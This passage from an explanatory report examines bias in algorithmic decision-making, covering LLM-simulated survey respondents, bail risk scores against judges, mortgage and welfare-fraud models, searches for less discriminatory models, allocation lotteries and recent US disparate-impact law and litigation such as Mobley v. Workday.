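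A likely reason is that these later stages reward one best answer. If most raters prefer answer A to answer B, a model scores best by always giving A. This is useful when someone wants a correct answer, but it makes the model worse at representing a divided public.

Jang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o with personas and questions from Pew surveys. They repeated some combinations of persona and question 50 times each, and for 57% of these the model gave the same answer every time. Raising the temperature, which makes the output more random, could not fix the worst cases. In some of the tests with stated proportions, the model gave one option more than a million times the probability of the next. Restoring a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the maximum is 2.

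The model retained some information about how opinions vary. When the researchers asked it to estimate the percentage of the public choosing each option, the distance from the Pew results fell from 0.46 to 0.22. But 22 in every 100 answers would still have to change to match the real survey, and nobody can check such an estimate for a group that no pollster has surveyed.

These experiments do not show how much each cause contributes. The original models also did poorly on some of the tasks, and all three pairs were small. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) finds a similar loss of variety in more than one setting, but does not establish why the loss is larger in some settings than in others.

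### Who uses simulated opinion?

Researchers have used simulated respondents in psychology, economics, sociology and marketing, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025). Peng and colleagues mention that Simile, a company based on the early interview project, raised $100 million. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* discusses the use of simulated respondents in policymaking, but describes digital twins of public opinion as still emerging.

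Some uses of simulations depend less than others on describing a group accurately. Bafna and colleagues suggest using simulations to choose survey questions, and then asking real people. A poor prediction might waste space on the questionnaire, but it would not become a published finding about Black residents or conservatives. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, similarly distinguishes forecasts from measurements. An election forecaster doesn't have to interview anyone because the vote count will eventually show whether the forecast was right, but there is no such count to check an estimate of what a group thinks. Deane (2026) explains in *How Pew Research Center is* that the Pew Research Center does not use AI to create or model public opinion.

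The studies described here measure errors in answers, and none of them checks whether a product or policy based on simulated opinion served some groups worse. That harm could be serious if a city relied on the simulated survey in the first example and closed its centre to cars without expecting any opposition. Wang and colleagues also object to replacing members of marginalised groups with a model, even one that predicts their answers well, because others have often spoken for these groups and ignored what they wanted. Better predictions would not answer that objection, since members of these groups would still have had no say.

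## Are the predictions more unequal than the human decisions they replace?

The obvious way to judge a simulated survey is against real people's answers, and a risk score against the decisions of the judge, loan officer or caseworker it would replace. A biased score may still be fairer than a biased person, so the second comparison matters, but it is difficult to make.

One obstacle is the selective labels problem described earlier, since nobody knows how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Another is that officials have aims other than accurate prediction, which *Man and machine* discusses as the omitted payoff problem. For example, a judge might imprison a low-risk fraudster as punishment, and a researcher who treated that sentence as a prediction of reoffending would wrongly count it as a bad forecast.

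A score is also rarely the only basis for a decision. Suppose 80% of White defendants and 70% of Black defendants are recommended for release based on their scores. If judges reject 10% of those recommendations for White defendants and 20% for Black defendants, 72% of White defendants and 56% of Black defendants are released. An audit of the score alone would find a gap of 10 percentage points, but the gap in actual releases is 16.

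### Simulated bail decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues reduced some of these problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City. The law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so other aims should matter less. They used differences in leniency between judges, as described earlier, to estimate the missing outcomes of detained defendants. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, they tried a range of assumptions.

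*Man and machine* reports that detaining the defendants whom an algorithm rated riskiest could have cut crime (mostly failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%. The judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges detained extra defendants from across the whole range of risk, rather than only the riskiest. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of something minor and to treat low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous. A model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better than the judges, probably because it left out some of their inconsistency.

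*Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) reports similar inconsistency among judges. Some released more than 90% of defendants without bail, and others only 50%. By following a statistical rule, nearly every judge could have released more people and still had fewer of them miss court.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that an algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) argues that Black and Hispanic defendants would benefit most from a 42% cut in the number of people jailed, because they account for nearly 90% of jail spells. For example, if judges detained 30% of Black defendants and 20% of White defendants, cutting both rates by 42% would lower them to 17.4% and 11.6%. The gap would fall from 10 percentage points to 5.8, but Black defendants would still be one and a half times as likely to be jailed as White defendants.

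That benefit depends on a court using the better predictions to release more people, and on the researchers' assumptions about what judges are trying to achieve. Rambachan (2024), also reviewed in *Man and machine*, relaxed those assumptions using the same data. He estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes about risk, and found that an algorithm did better than judges in the cases where they make such mistakes. The results of replacing every decision with the algorithm's were more ambiguous, and depended on how a policymaker weighs crime against detention.

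### The same city at the same release rate

The bail algorithm described earlier, which Arnold, Dobbie and Hull built for New York, released the same share of defendants as the city's judges did. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) applied the same measure of discrimination to the judges.

| Percentage points by which White release rates exceed Black ones | Judges | Algorithm |
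|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 6.8 | 10.4 |
| Defendants with the same potential for misconduct | 4.2 | 7.9 |

At the same overall release rate, the algorithm's recommendations were more unequal than the judges' decisions, even though the algorithm did not use race. A simpler model inspired by a widely used bail score had a gap of 6.7 points.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, explain how a model that ignores race can produce such a gap. For a linear score, the gap between equally risky Black and White defendants is

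gap = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + Γ₃β₃ + …

Each β is the weight the model gives to one input, such as previous convictions. Each Γ is the average difference in that input between Black and White defendants with the same potential for misconduct. Suppose past policing left Black defendants with, on average, 0.4 more convictions than equally risky White defendants, and the model adds five points of risk per conviction. That input alone would raise Black defendants' scores by an average of two points. In New York, nearly all the inputs the team examined also raised Black defendants' scores, and a conventional score was 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for equally risky White ones.

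The judges' inconsistency may have kept the racial gap in their decisions smaller. A lottery that released 73% of defendants would produce no racial gap, because it would ignore everything about them, including their risk. Judges are a little like that lottery when they respond to irrelevant details or their own tiredness. A model that follows the criminal record more consistently can be more accurate overall while carrying over more of the record's inequality.

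The algorithm's racial gap in release rates comes mainly from defendants who would miss court or be arrested again. Estimates in Arnold and colleagues' study of algorithms imply that it would release about 65% of the White defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among people who would do neither, the rates are about 85% and 83%, a difference that chance could explain. Someone concerned mainly about needless detention may therefore find the result less troubling than the 7.9-point average gap suggests.

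These results are compatible with those of Kleinberg and colleagues. The algorithm's gap shrank as the release rate rose and nearly disappeared when almost everyone was released, so a court that used the predictions to detain fewer people would also reduce the gap. The team could also remove the average gap in risk scores by subtracting the Γ differences from the inputs. The corrected model's squared error was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's, because the team also corrected for the missing outcomes of detained defendants. But the Γ adjustment uses each defendant's race, and it is unclear whether that is legal.

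### What judges do with a score

In practice, risk scores have changed bail decisions much less than the simulations suggest they could. The first randomised field trial tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a US bail score, in 1,891 cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports preliminary results in which the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences. There was some evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men rated as risky.

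In the later results, reported in *Man and machine*, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation about 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see it, whatever the defendant's race or sex. The PSA's recommendations would have wrongly imposed cash bail more often than the judges did. So the success of the algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues built doesn't show that the scores courts use are better than judges.

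Judges' freedom to override a score can help or harm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compared each judge's record in a large mid-Atlantic US city with what would have happened if the court had released the same number of people strictly by score. On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

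The other 10% of judges were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They were much less likely than the weaker judges to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the weaker judges said they put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the stronger ones said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. The study covered only 62 judges, so its findings about what distinguishes the stronger ones are tentative.

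The wording of a recommendation can matter as well as the prediction behind it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a natural experiment in Kentucky in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation gives judges some protection from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. But judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for White defendants with the same risk score, according to Albright's slides.

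*Man and machine* describes a similar problem in Virginia, where a score recommended which offenders should avoid prison. Judges who departed from the recommendations tended to give Black offenders longer sentences. They also gave the advice less weight over time. In both states, a racial gap could come from how judges used a score, even if the score were fair.

### Who gains from a better mortgage model?

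In lending, the best evidence compares an older type of model with a newer one. In *Predictably Unequal*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2023) study what happens when mortgage lenders replace traditional statistical models with machine learning. A traditional model may fit a straight line to the relationship between a borrower's debts and the risk of default. If the true relationship is a curve, a more flexible model will predict better, but it will also raise some borrowers' estimated risk.

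Suppose the true risk of default is 3% for borrowers with low debts, 4% for those with medium debts and 9% for those with high debts. Four-fifths of borrowers belong to a group in which everyone has medium debts. The other fifth belong to a group in which half have low debts and half have high debts.

| Debts | Who has them | Straight-line estimate | Flexible estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Half the smaller group | 1.4% | 3% |
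| Medium | All the larger group | 4.4% | 4% |
| High | Half the smaller group | 7.4% | 9% |

The flexible model estimates everyone's risk correctly, but its estimates are higher than the straight-line model's for every member of the smaller group and lower for every member of the larger one. Both groups have the same average debts. The smaller group's estimates rise because its members' debts vary more, and the straight-line model understated the risk of people with especially low or high debts.

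A flexible model can also infer a borrower's group from combinations of other facts, which the researchers call triangulation. If default rates differ between groups for reasons missing from the file, the model can predict defaults better by partly reconstructing the group membership that the lender left out. An improvement in accuracy might therefore come from a better estimate of how debt relates to default or from a hidden proxy for race.

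Using data on US mortgages, Fuster and colleagues found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were disproportionately less likely to gain from machine learning. In their model of a competitive credit market, machine learning also widened differences in interest rates, both between groups and within them. But in a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, the researchers say that it helped disadvantaged groups get mortgages. In a separate summary, FinRegLab says that approvals would probably rise for every group, while average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

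More people can get loans even if the average predicted risk doesn't fall. Suppose an old model gives each of 100 applicants a 12% risk of default, and the lender refuses everyone above 10%. A better model might give 60 of them an 8% risk and the other 40 an 18% risk. The average is still 12%, but 60 people now get a loan. An auditor who looked only at approvals would conclude that the new model had helped, while one who looked only at interest rates might conclude the opposite.

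The study's main limitation here is that it compares two models with each other, so it cannot show whether either is more unequal than a loan officer's judgement. The interest rates and approvals also come from a simplified market, and competition, bargaining or a lender's own rules could change the results. Neither model, however flexible, can get much information out of the thin credit files discussed earlier.

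### Welfare investigations

Governments use similar models to decide which benefit claims to investigate for mistakes or fraud. An investigation can do harm even if officials find nothing wrong, because they may demand bank statements or visit people's homes. Much of the evidence comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom. Its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) examines a model in Rotterdam. The city told the reporters that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

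Sweden provides better data. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* examines a model that the Social Insurance Agency used for payments to parents who stay home with sick children. The data cover 6,129 claims that officials investigated in 2017, of which the model had selected 5,082 and the agency had picked 1,047 at random. The random cases show how often each group made mistakes, regardless of whom the model or an official suspected.

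| Comparison | How many times as likely to be selected | How many times as likely to be wrongly selected, among people with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | More than 1.5 | More than 1.7 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | Nearly 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Without and with a university degree | More than 3.3 | More than 3 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | More than 3 |

The case is clearest for women, who made no more mistakes than men in the random sample. Women the model flagged were also slightly less likely to have made mistakes than men it flagged. In the other three disadvantaged groups, people the model flagged were more likely to have made mistakes than those flagged in the comparison groups. That weakens the claim that the model applied a stricter standard to these three groups, though it doesn't justify the size of the gaps. Lighthouse Reports also objects that these groups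 made up a larger share of the people flagged than of those who made mistakes in the random sample. The cutoff may explain some of that difference, as in the earlier loan example.

A very unequal model could pass the agency's own fairness test. In the first step, a group failed if its share of the people selected was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. If women were 50% of the random sample, they could be 79% of those selected, nearly four times the share of men, and still pass. The agency would then skip the second step, which compared a group's share of the people selected with its share of the correct selections.

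The agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that wrongly selecting some groups more often was not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. This review may protect people from wrongly losing their benefits, but they are still investigated. The agency also refused to say whether it had trained its models on random samples, so it is unclear whether the inequality came from earlier officials' choices. Computer Weekly reports that the agency suspended the model after Sweden's data protection authority began looking into it in June 2025. Amnesty International says the agency had used the system since at least 2013.

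### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures with Smart Check, a model meant to reduce the number of welfare applicants under investigation, find more of the applications with real problems, and treat vulnerable groups fairly. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of which directly stated gender or ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

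The city trained the system on past investigations of cases that caseworkers had chosen. It admitted that deciding which of those cases had deserved investigation was partly subjective. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

City experts then checked the first model's choices on applications from 2021 and 2022, without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

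| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with no problem | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

As with COMPAS, which group fared worse depends on the measure. Among applicants with no problem, the non-Dutch were much more likely to be flagged, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data were labelled "investigation worthy", compared with 47% of the Dutch. The non-Dutch applicants may have made more mistakes in their applications, or the people who assigned the labels may have judged them more strictly.

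The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row of the table, to spread unnecessary investigations evenly. On that measure, the first model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. The caseworkers, by contrast, appeared less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants, but they were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training cases. Among people who had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among people who had not, it did the reverse. This weakened the link between foreign nationality and suspicion in the data, and almost removed the gap between how often Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged. But the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

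From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, reversing the earlier bias. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations, but the chance that an investigation would find a problem barely changed. The city shelved the model in November 2023.

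Lighthouse Reports thinks the cutoff was too low, because people who deserved investigation were much more common in the training data than among real applicants. A higher cutoff would have reduced the number of investigations, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. It may have arisen because the city fitted its correction to past cases that differed from the people who applied in 2023. The pilot could not show whether caseworkers would have done better that summer, because the model had completely replaced their initial screening. The reporters relied on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

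### When a model narrows the gap

Prejudice varies from one official to another, whereas a model applies the same weights to every case. In New York, Arnold and colleagues estimated that 87% of bail judges discriminated against Black defendants. Discrimination was greater among judges who were stricter, saw fewer Black defendants or were not newly appointed. If half the judges in a court have no racial gap and half have a gap of eight points, the average gap is four points. A model with a four-point gap in every case would be just as unequal on average, but a Black defendant's chances would no longer depend on which judge hears the case.

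Variation among judges also lets a court reduce discrimination by targeting some of them. In a simulation, Arnold and colleagues cut average discrimination by 36% when they set release quotas for only the most discriminatory judges. A court that uses a single model has no such outliers, so it has to change the model itself.

Whether a model narrows the gap between two groups depends on how much of the gap comes from their records and how much from officials' prejudice. Suppose officials treat the groups eight points apart, five because of differences in their records and three because of prejudice. A model might remove the three points due to prejudice but follow the records more strictly, raising the five points to seven. The gap would then narrow from eight points to seven. If prejudice had added only one point, the same model would widen the gap from six points to seven.

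Bail scores are therefore most likely to help when judges depart from the evidence in ways that hurt Black defendants and the court uses better predictions to detain fewer people. They are more likely to widen the gap when the court keeps detaining as many people and the model relies heavily on records of unequal policing. Amsterdam's first model had little chance of reducing bias against non-Dutch applicants, because the caseworkers it was meant to replace did not appear to have that bias.

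## What reduces the harm, and what does it cost?

Amsterdam's correction nearly equalised one error rate across groups in old cases, but the bias reversed when the city used the model on new cases. Adjusting a model until a gap disappears can leave its cause in place. Remedies aimed at a known cause have done better, although only the health-score result in this table comes from a product in use.

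| Cause | Remedy | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label misses what matters | Predict health as well as cost (Obermeyer and colleagues) | Black patients' excess of chronic conditions at the same score fell by 84% | May select fewer of the most expensive patients |
| Noisy credit files | More informative records (Blattner and Nelson) | Closed about half the gap in mortgage approvals, in a simulation | Lenders must find new information about borrowers |
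| A badly placed cutoff | Move the cutoff (Wang and Russakovsky) | Average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001 | Developers must know the true shares |
| Patrols decide which crimes police record | Discard some of the crimes officers find (Ensign and colleagues) | Simulated patrols came close to the correct shares | Less data and noisier results |

### The price of more data

Extra records help most when a group has very few. If 10% of a group's borrowers default, a lender's estimate of that rate has a standard error of 3 percentage points with records on 100 borrowers, 1.5 points with 400 and 0.3 points with 10,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many records.

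Random sampling is a wasteful way to find members of small groups. To get 400 borrowers from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, a lender would need to sample about 400,000 people at random. Recruiting directly from the group would take only 400, but the lender would have to know who belongs to it.

The lender must also make loans to these people to learn who repays. In the earlier example, a repaid loan earned $1,000 and a default lost $9,000. If 15% of the new borrowers default, the lender loses an average of $500 per loan, or $200,000 on 400 loans. It may recover the money by finding good borrowers it used to refuse. But once the repayments appear in shared credit files, its competitors can find those borrowers too, so each lender has less reason to pay for the data.

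### Searching among equally accurate models

A lender can sometimes reduce disparate impact without new data. Several models may be equally accurate overall but disagree about individual people, a situation researchers call model multiplicity. Suppose 200 people apply for loans, 100 from each of two groups, and 60 people in each group would repay.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Wrong decisions | Impact ratio for group B |
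|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70 | 40 | 40 of 200 | 0.57 |
| Second model | 60 | 56 | 40 of 200 | 0.93 |

As long as a model falls short of the best possible accuracy, another model exists that is about as accurate but makes different predictions. A less discriminatory model will therefore often be available, unless the company happened to choose the least discriminatory one already. Black, Raghavan and Barocas drew attention to this opportunity in 2022, and *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that companies should have to use it. The paper concludes that a company can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model with some effort, though finding the least discriminatory one is difficult.

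In a simple search, a developer trains hundreds of versions of a model with different inputs, settings or random starting points. The developer discards any that predict worse than the current model and compares the gaps between groups in the rest. This takes computing power and staff time.

When a developer tests many models and picks the best, luck can make the chosen model look better than it is. Suppose 100 models would each approve 30% of a group in the long run, and the developer tests them on 200 members of that group. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best model would typically appear to approve about 38%. The models are tested on the same applicants, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller, but the developer still needs fresh data to check the chosen model. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*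 (2024) therefore defines a less discriminatory algorithm by how it should perform on new cases, not by its measured results on one dataset.

The same paper proves that finding a model with a smaller gap at a given level of usefulness is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. The more optimistic claim can still hold, because a search can succeed in ordinary cases without any guarantee for the hardest ones. But a failed search is weak evidence that no better model exists.

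Two equally accurate models can also differ in value to the business. In the example, the first model approves 95 people who would repay and 15 who would default, while the second approves 98 and 18. At the earlier prices, the three extra good loans earn $3,000 and the three extra defaults lose $27,000. The lender could reasonably call the second model worse, and would need to search among models with similar profits.

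Searching for a less discriminatory model cannot repair a bad label either. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) points out that developers measure multiplicity on the labelled data they have. If those labels use cost as a proxy for illness, developers will be choosing among good predictors of cost. The search also cannot help qualified people whom every accurate model rates as risky.

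### A group missing from the sample

Many firms can also fail the same people because they trained their models on the same dataset. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether several models trained on one dataset can fail together as rarely as models trained on separate datasets.

Their simplest example is a small group of qualified people who differ from everyone else in the data. If the group is a share p of the population, a random sample of n people contains none of its members with probability

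(1 − p)ⁿ

A random sample of 1,000 people has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including no one from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population, even though such samples include one member on average. Ten employers who trained their models on a sample with no members of the group might all reject everyone in that group, while their models remained accurate overall.

Guessing cannot solve this problem. Without evidence about which unfamiliar applicants are qualified, a model would have to accept many kinds of them to have a good chance of including the qualified kind, and it would then make too many mistakes elsewhere. An accurate model can therefore accept only a few of these kinds. In the paper's worst-case example, when the qualified group is absent from the data, the models together accept so few kinds that at least half the time every model misses that group.

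More data quickly reduces the risk. A sample of about 4,600 people has a 1% chance of missing the group, and one of about 6,900 has a 0.1% chance. Each tenfold reduction in risk requires roughly 2,300 more people. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the sample must grow this way, in proportion to the logarithm of 1 ÷ risk. One record from the group may be enough in their example, but a real model would usually need many more to learn the group's pattern.

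### When training again helps

Training software usually sets a model's initial weights at random and shuffles the records, so a firm could train on the same data as its competitors and still get a different model. Whether that helps a rejected applicant depends on why the models fail. Suppose five firms each train a model, and each model has a 20% chance of misjudging a particular applicant.

| Source of the mistake | All five fail: same data, fresh randomness | All five fail: separate data |
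|---|---|---|
| One sample in five is misleading about people like this applicant | 20% | 0.03% |
| One random start in five leads to the wrong answer | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Training a model again on the same data may correct a mistake about an applicant if the random start caused it. A mistake caused by the sample recurs in every run, and only new data helps. A firm can get some idea of the cause by training several times on the same data. If the prediction about the applicant never changes, further runs are unlikely to help.

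Cohen and colleagues prove that fresh randomness works when a training method is replicable. A method is ρ-replicable for a given person if, with its random choices held fixed, two independent samples lead to the same prediction about that person with probability at least 1 − ρ. The data then have little influence on its mistakes, so most of them must come from the random choices, which a new run replaces. Let q be the chance that one run gets the person wrong, and suppose it is below one half. For at least a share 1 − √ρ of samples, the chance that all k runs fail is no more than

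(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q at 5%, ρ at 0.01% and five runs, this limit is about 0.002%, and it applies to at least 99% of samples. But the data needed to make a method replicable grows roughly with 1 ÷ ρ², which here is 100 million, while giving each of five models its own sample multiplies the data by only five. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend separate samples unless a firm needs replicability for another reason.

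The guarantee also leaves out people whom the method misjudges in more than half of its runs, and they are the most likely to be turned away everywhere. If a method has a 98% chance of producing a model with an error rate of 2% or less, up to 8% of people could be in this group.

When no new data are available, firms could divide what they have. Cohen and colleagues cite a result in which two models are trained on separate halves of a dataset. On average, both fail on the same case less often than the usual upper limit on the error rate of one model trained on all the data. The proof requires that some available rule predicts every case perfectly, which no lender or employer can expect. Suppose a model misjudges 4% of people when trained on all the data and 6% when trained on half. If everyone is equally likely to be misjudged, both half-data models misjudge only 0.36% of people. If some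 people are simply hard to predict, both could misjudge the same 6%, which is worse than the 4% misjudged by the single model.

Splitting also adds no information about a missing group. If two firms each take half of the sample of 1,000, the chance that both miss the 0.1% group is still 37%, and there is now also a 48% chance that exactly one of them misses it.

### Lotteries near the cutoff

Some people pass under one of several equally accurate models and fail under another, so an arbitrary choice of model decides their result. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) propose giving these people a chance through a lottery instead. They start from Broome's view that someone with a slightly weaker claim to something scarce should have a slightly smaller chance of getting it, rather than none.

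Taken literally, this leads to a lottery that everyone enters. The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that it would be very unfair if someone with a far weaker claim won. Jain and colleagues accept the point and propose a partial lottery, which gives some places to the strongest candidates and fills the rest by drawing lots among people near the cutoff.

Suppose three employers use the same ranking of 100 applicants, and each interviews 20. If they all interview the top 20, the other 80 people get no interview. If each employer instead interviews the top ten and draws another ten at random from the next 20, each person in the draw has a 50% chance at each employer. The chance of losing all three draws is 12.5%, so on average 72.5 people get no interview instead of 80. In exchange, each employer interviews about five people ranked between 21 and 30 in place of five it would have preferred. The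 draws must be separate, because if a shared vendor held one draw for all its clients, 80 people would again get no interview.

In Jain and colleagues' simulations, a partial lottery that lowered the expected success rate by 2% reduced systemic rejection by more than 20% when there were at least three decision-makers. The simulated decision-makers gave applicants nearly identical scores, so without a lottery they would have rejected many of the same people. A lottery would reduce systemic rejection less among employers who already disagree about whom to reject.

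The team then tested how much a lottery would reduce accuracy, using Swiss records from 2003 on 78,294 unemployed people who had received no special help. The task was to offer help to the quarter most likely to stay unemployed for at least a year. Without a lottery, an average of 63.3% of the people selected did stay unemployed that long, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. Drawing lots for half the places lowered the 63.3% figure by 0.8 percentage points, so about eight more of every 1,000 places would go to people who would have found work within a year anyway.

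A more selective lottery uses disagreement between models. The researchers trained 11 models on random halves of the data and gave a place to everyone all 11 ranked in the top quarter. The others entered a draw, with better odds if more models had ranked them that high.

| Type of model | Places decided by lottery | Success rate, no lottery | Lottery based on disagreement | Equally large lottery near the cutoff |
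|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32.2% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 73.7% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

The loss is small where the models mostly agree. Decision trees change a lot with the training data, so the lottery decided most of their places and the loss was larger. Drawing lots among people with unusual records was a poor trade-off, because it lost 0.4 to 0.7 points while affecting only 1% to 3% of places.

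Jain and colleagues argue that some of the apparent loss of accuracy may not be real, since scores near a cutoff are too uncertain to justify a strict ranking. They don't think the inconsistency of human judges and recruiters can substitute for a lottery, because prejudice can concentrate the bad results on the same groups. They also reject lotteries in criminal justice, where a court must decide each case on its own facts and defendants are not competing for anything. Where places are scarce, a lottery changes who gets them without creating more.

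### The federal retreat from disparate impact

US law once gave employers a strong reason to look for less discriminatory methods. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma or an intelligence test. The requirements excluded Black applicants at a higher rate than white applicants and weren't significantly related to job performance. Congress wrote liability for such requirements into Title VII in 1991.

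In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to give such cases low priority (Executive Order 14281), according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department's press release on the June 2026 opinion quotes the order's objection that disparate-impact liability treats differences in outcomes as nearly conclusive evidence of discrimination.

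That opinion is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It keeps the three-part test for disparate impact but makes each part easier for employers. A worker must show that the challenged practice, not another practice or outside factor, caused the gap. The employer then needs to show only that the practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Finally, the worker needs specific evidence that an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact is available. A hiring model with even a modest link to job performance would probably pass the second part.

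The opinion's main argument is that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the city of New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this broke the law.

This reasoning could also apply to the search for less discriminatory models. Under the opinion, even a race-neutral step counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. An employer that chose one of two equally accurate models because it selected more Black applicants might therefore face a claim from White applicants. The employer could reply that New Haven took away results people had already earned, whereas a developer choosing between models before anyone applies takes nothing from a particular person. Employers take a legal risk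 by adopting an alternative because it has less disparate impact, even though a worker can win a case by identifying that alternative.

The DOJ opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind courts. It also does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion makes it harder for employers to decide whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing produces less evidence that workers could use against it, but is also less likely to find a fault before a court does.

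### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched private case is a lawsuit filed in California in 2023 against Workday, a vendor of personnel software. Job applicants allege that its screening features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. In May 2025 the court provisionally let people with age claims join together, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

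On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse the applicants' request for wider group claims, in filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that two different companies built the three disputed features using different data. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people.

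These arguments, like the research on shared failure, depend on how much separate employers have in common when they buy from one vendor. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. A single verdict on all of them may make little sense if they configure the features very differently. But if they mostly keep the same model and settings, thousands of separate lawsuits would hide what the employers' decisions have in common.

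Missing data is a problem here too. Workday says the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the company handed over does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. The company also argues that applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that did not. That comparison is weak, because most people who join such a lawsuit have been rejected, whatever software the employer used. A better test would compare rejection rates among all applicants. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

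### New York, Connecticut and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit must report impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio and does not cover age. A large age penalty, like the one Bone and colleagues found in language models, could therefore go unnoticed. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day and reports that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement. A Connecticut law that came into effect on 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

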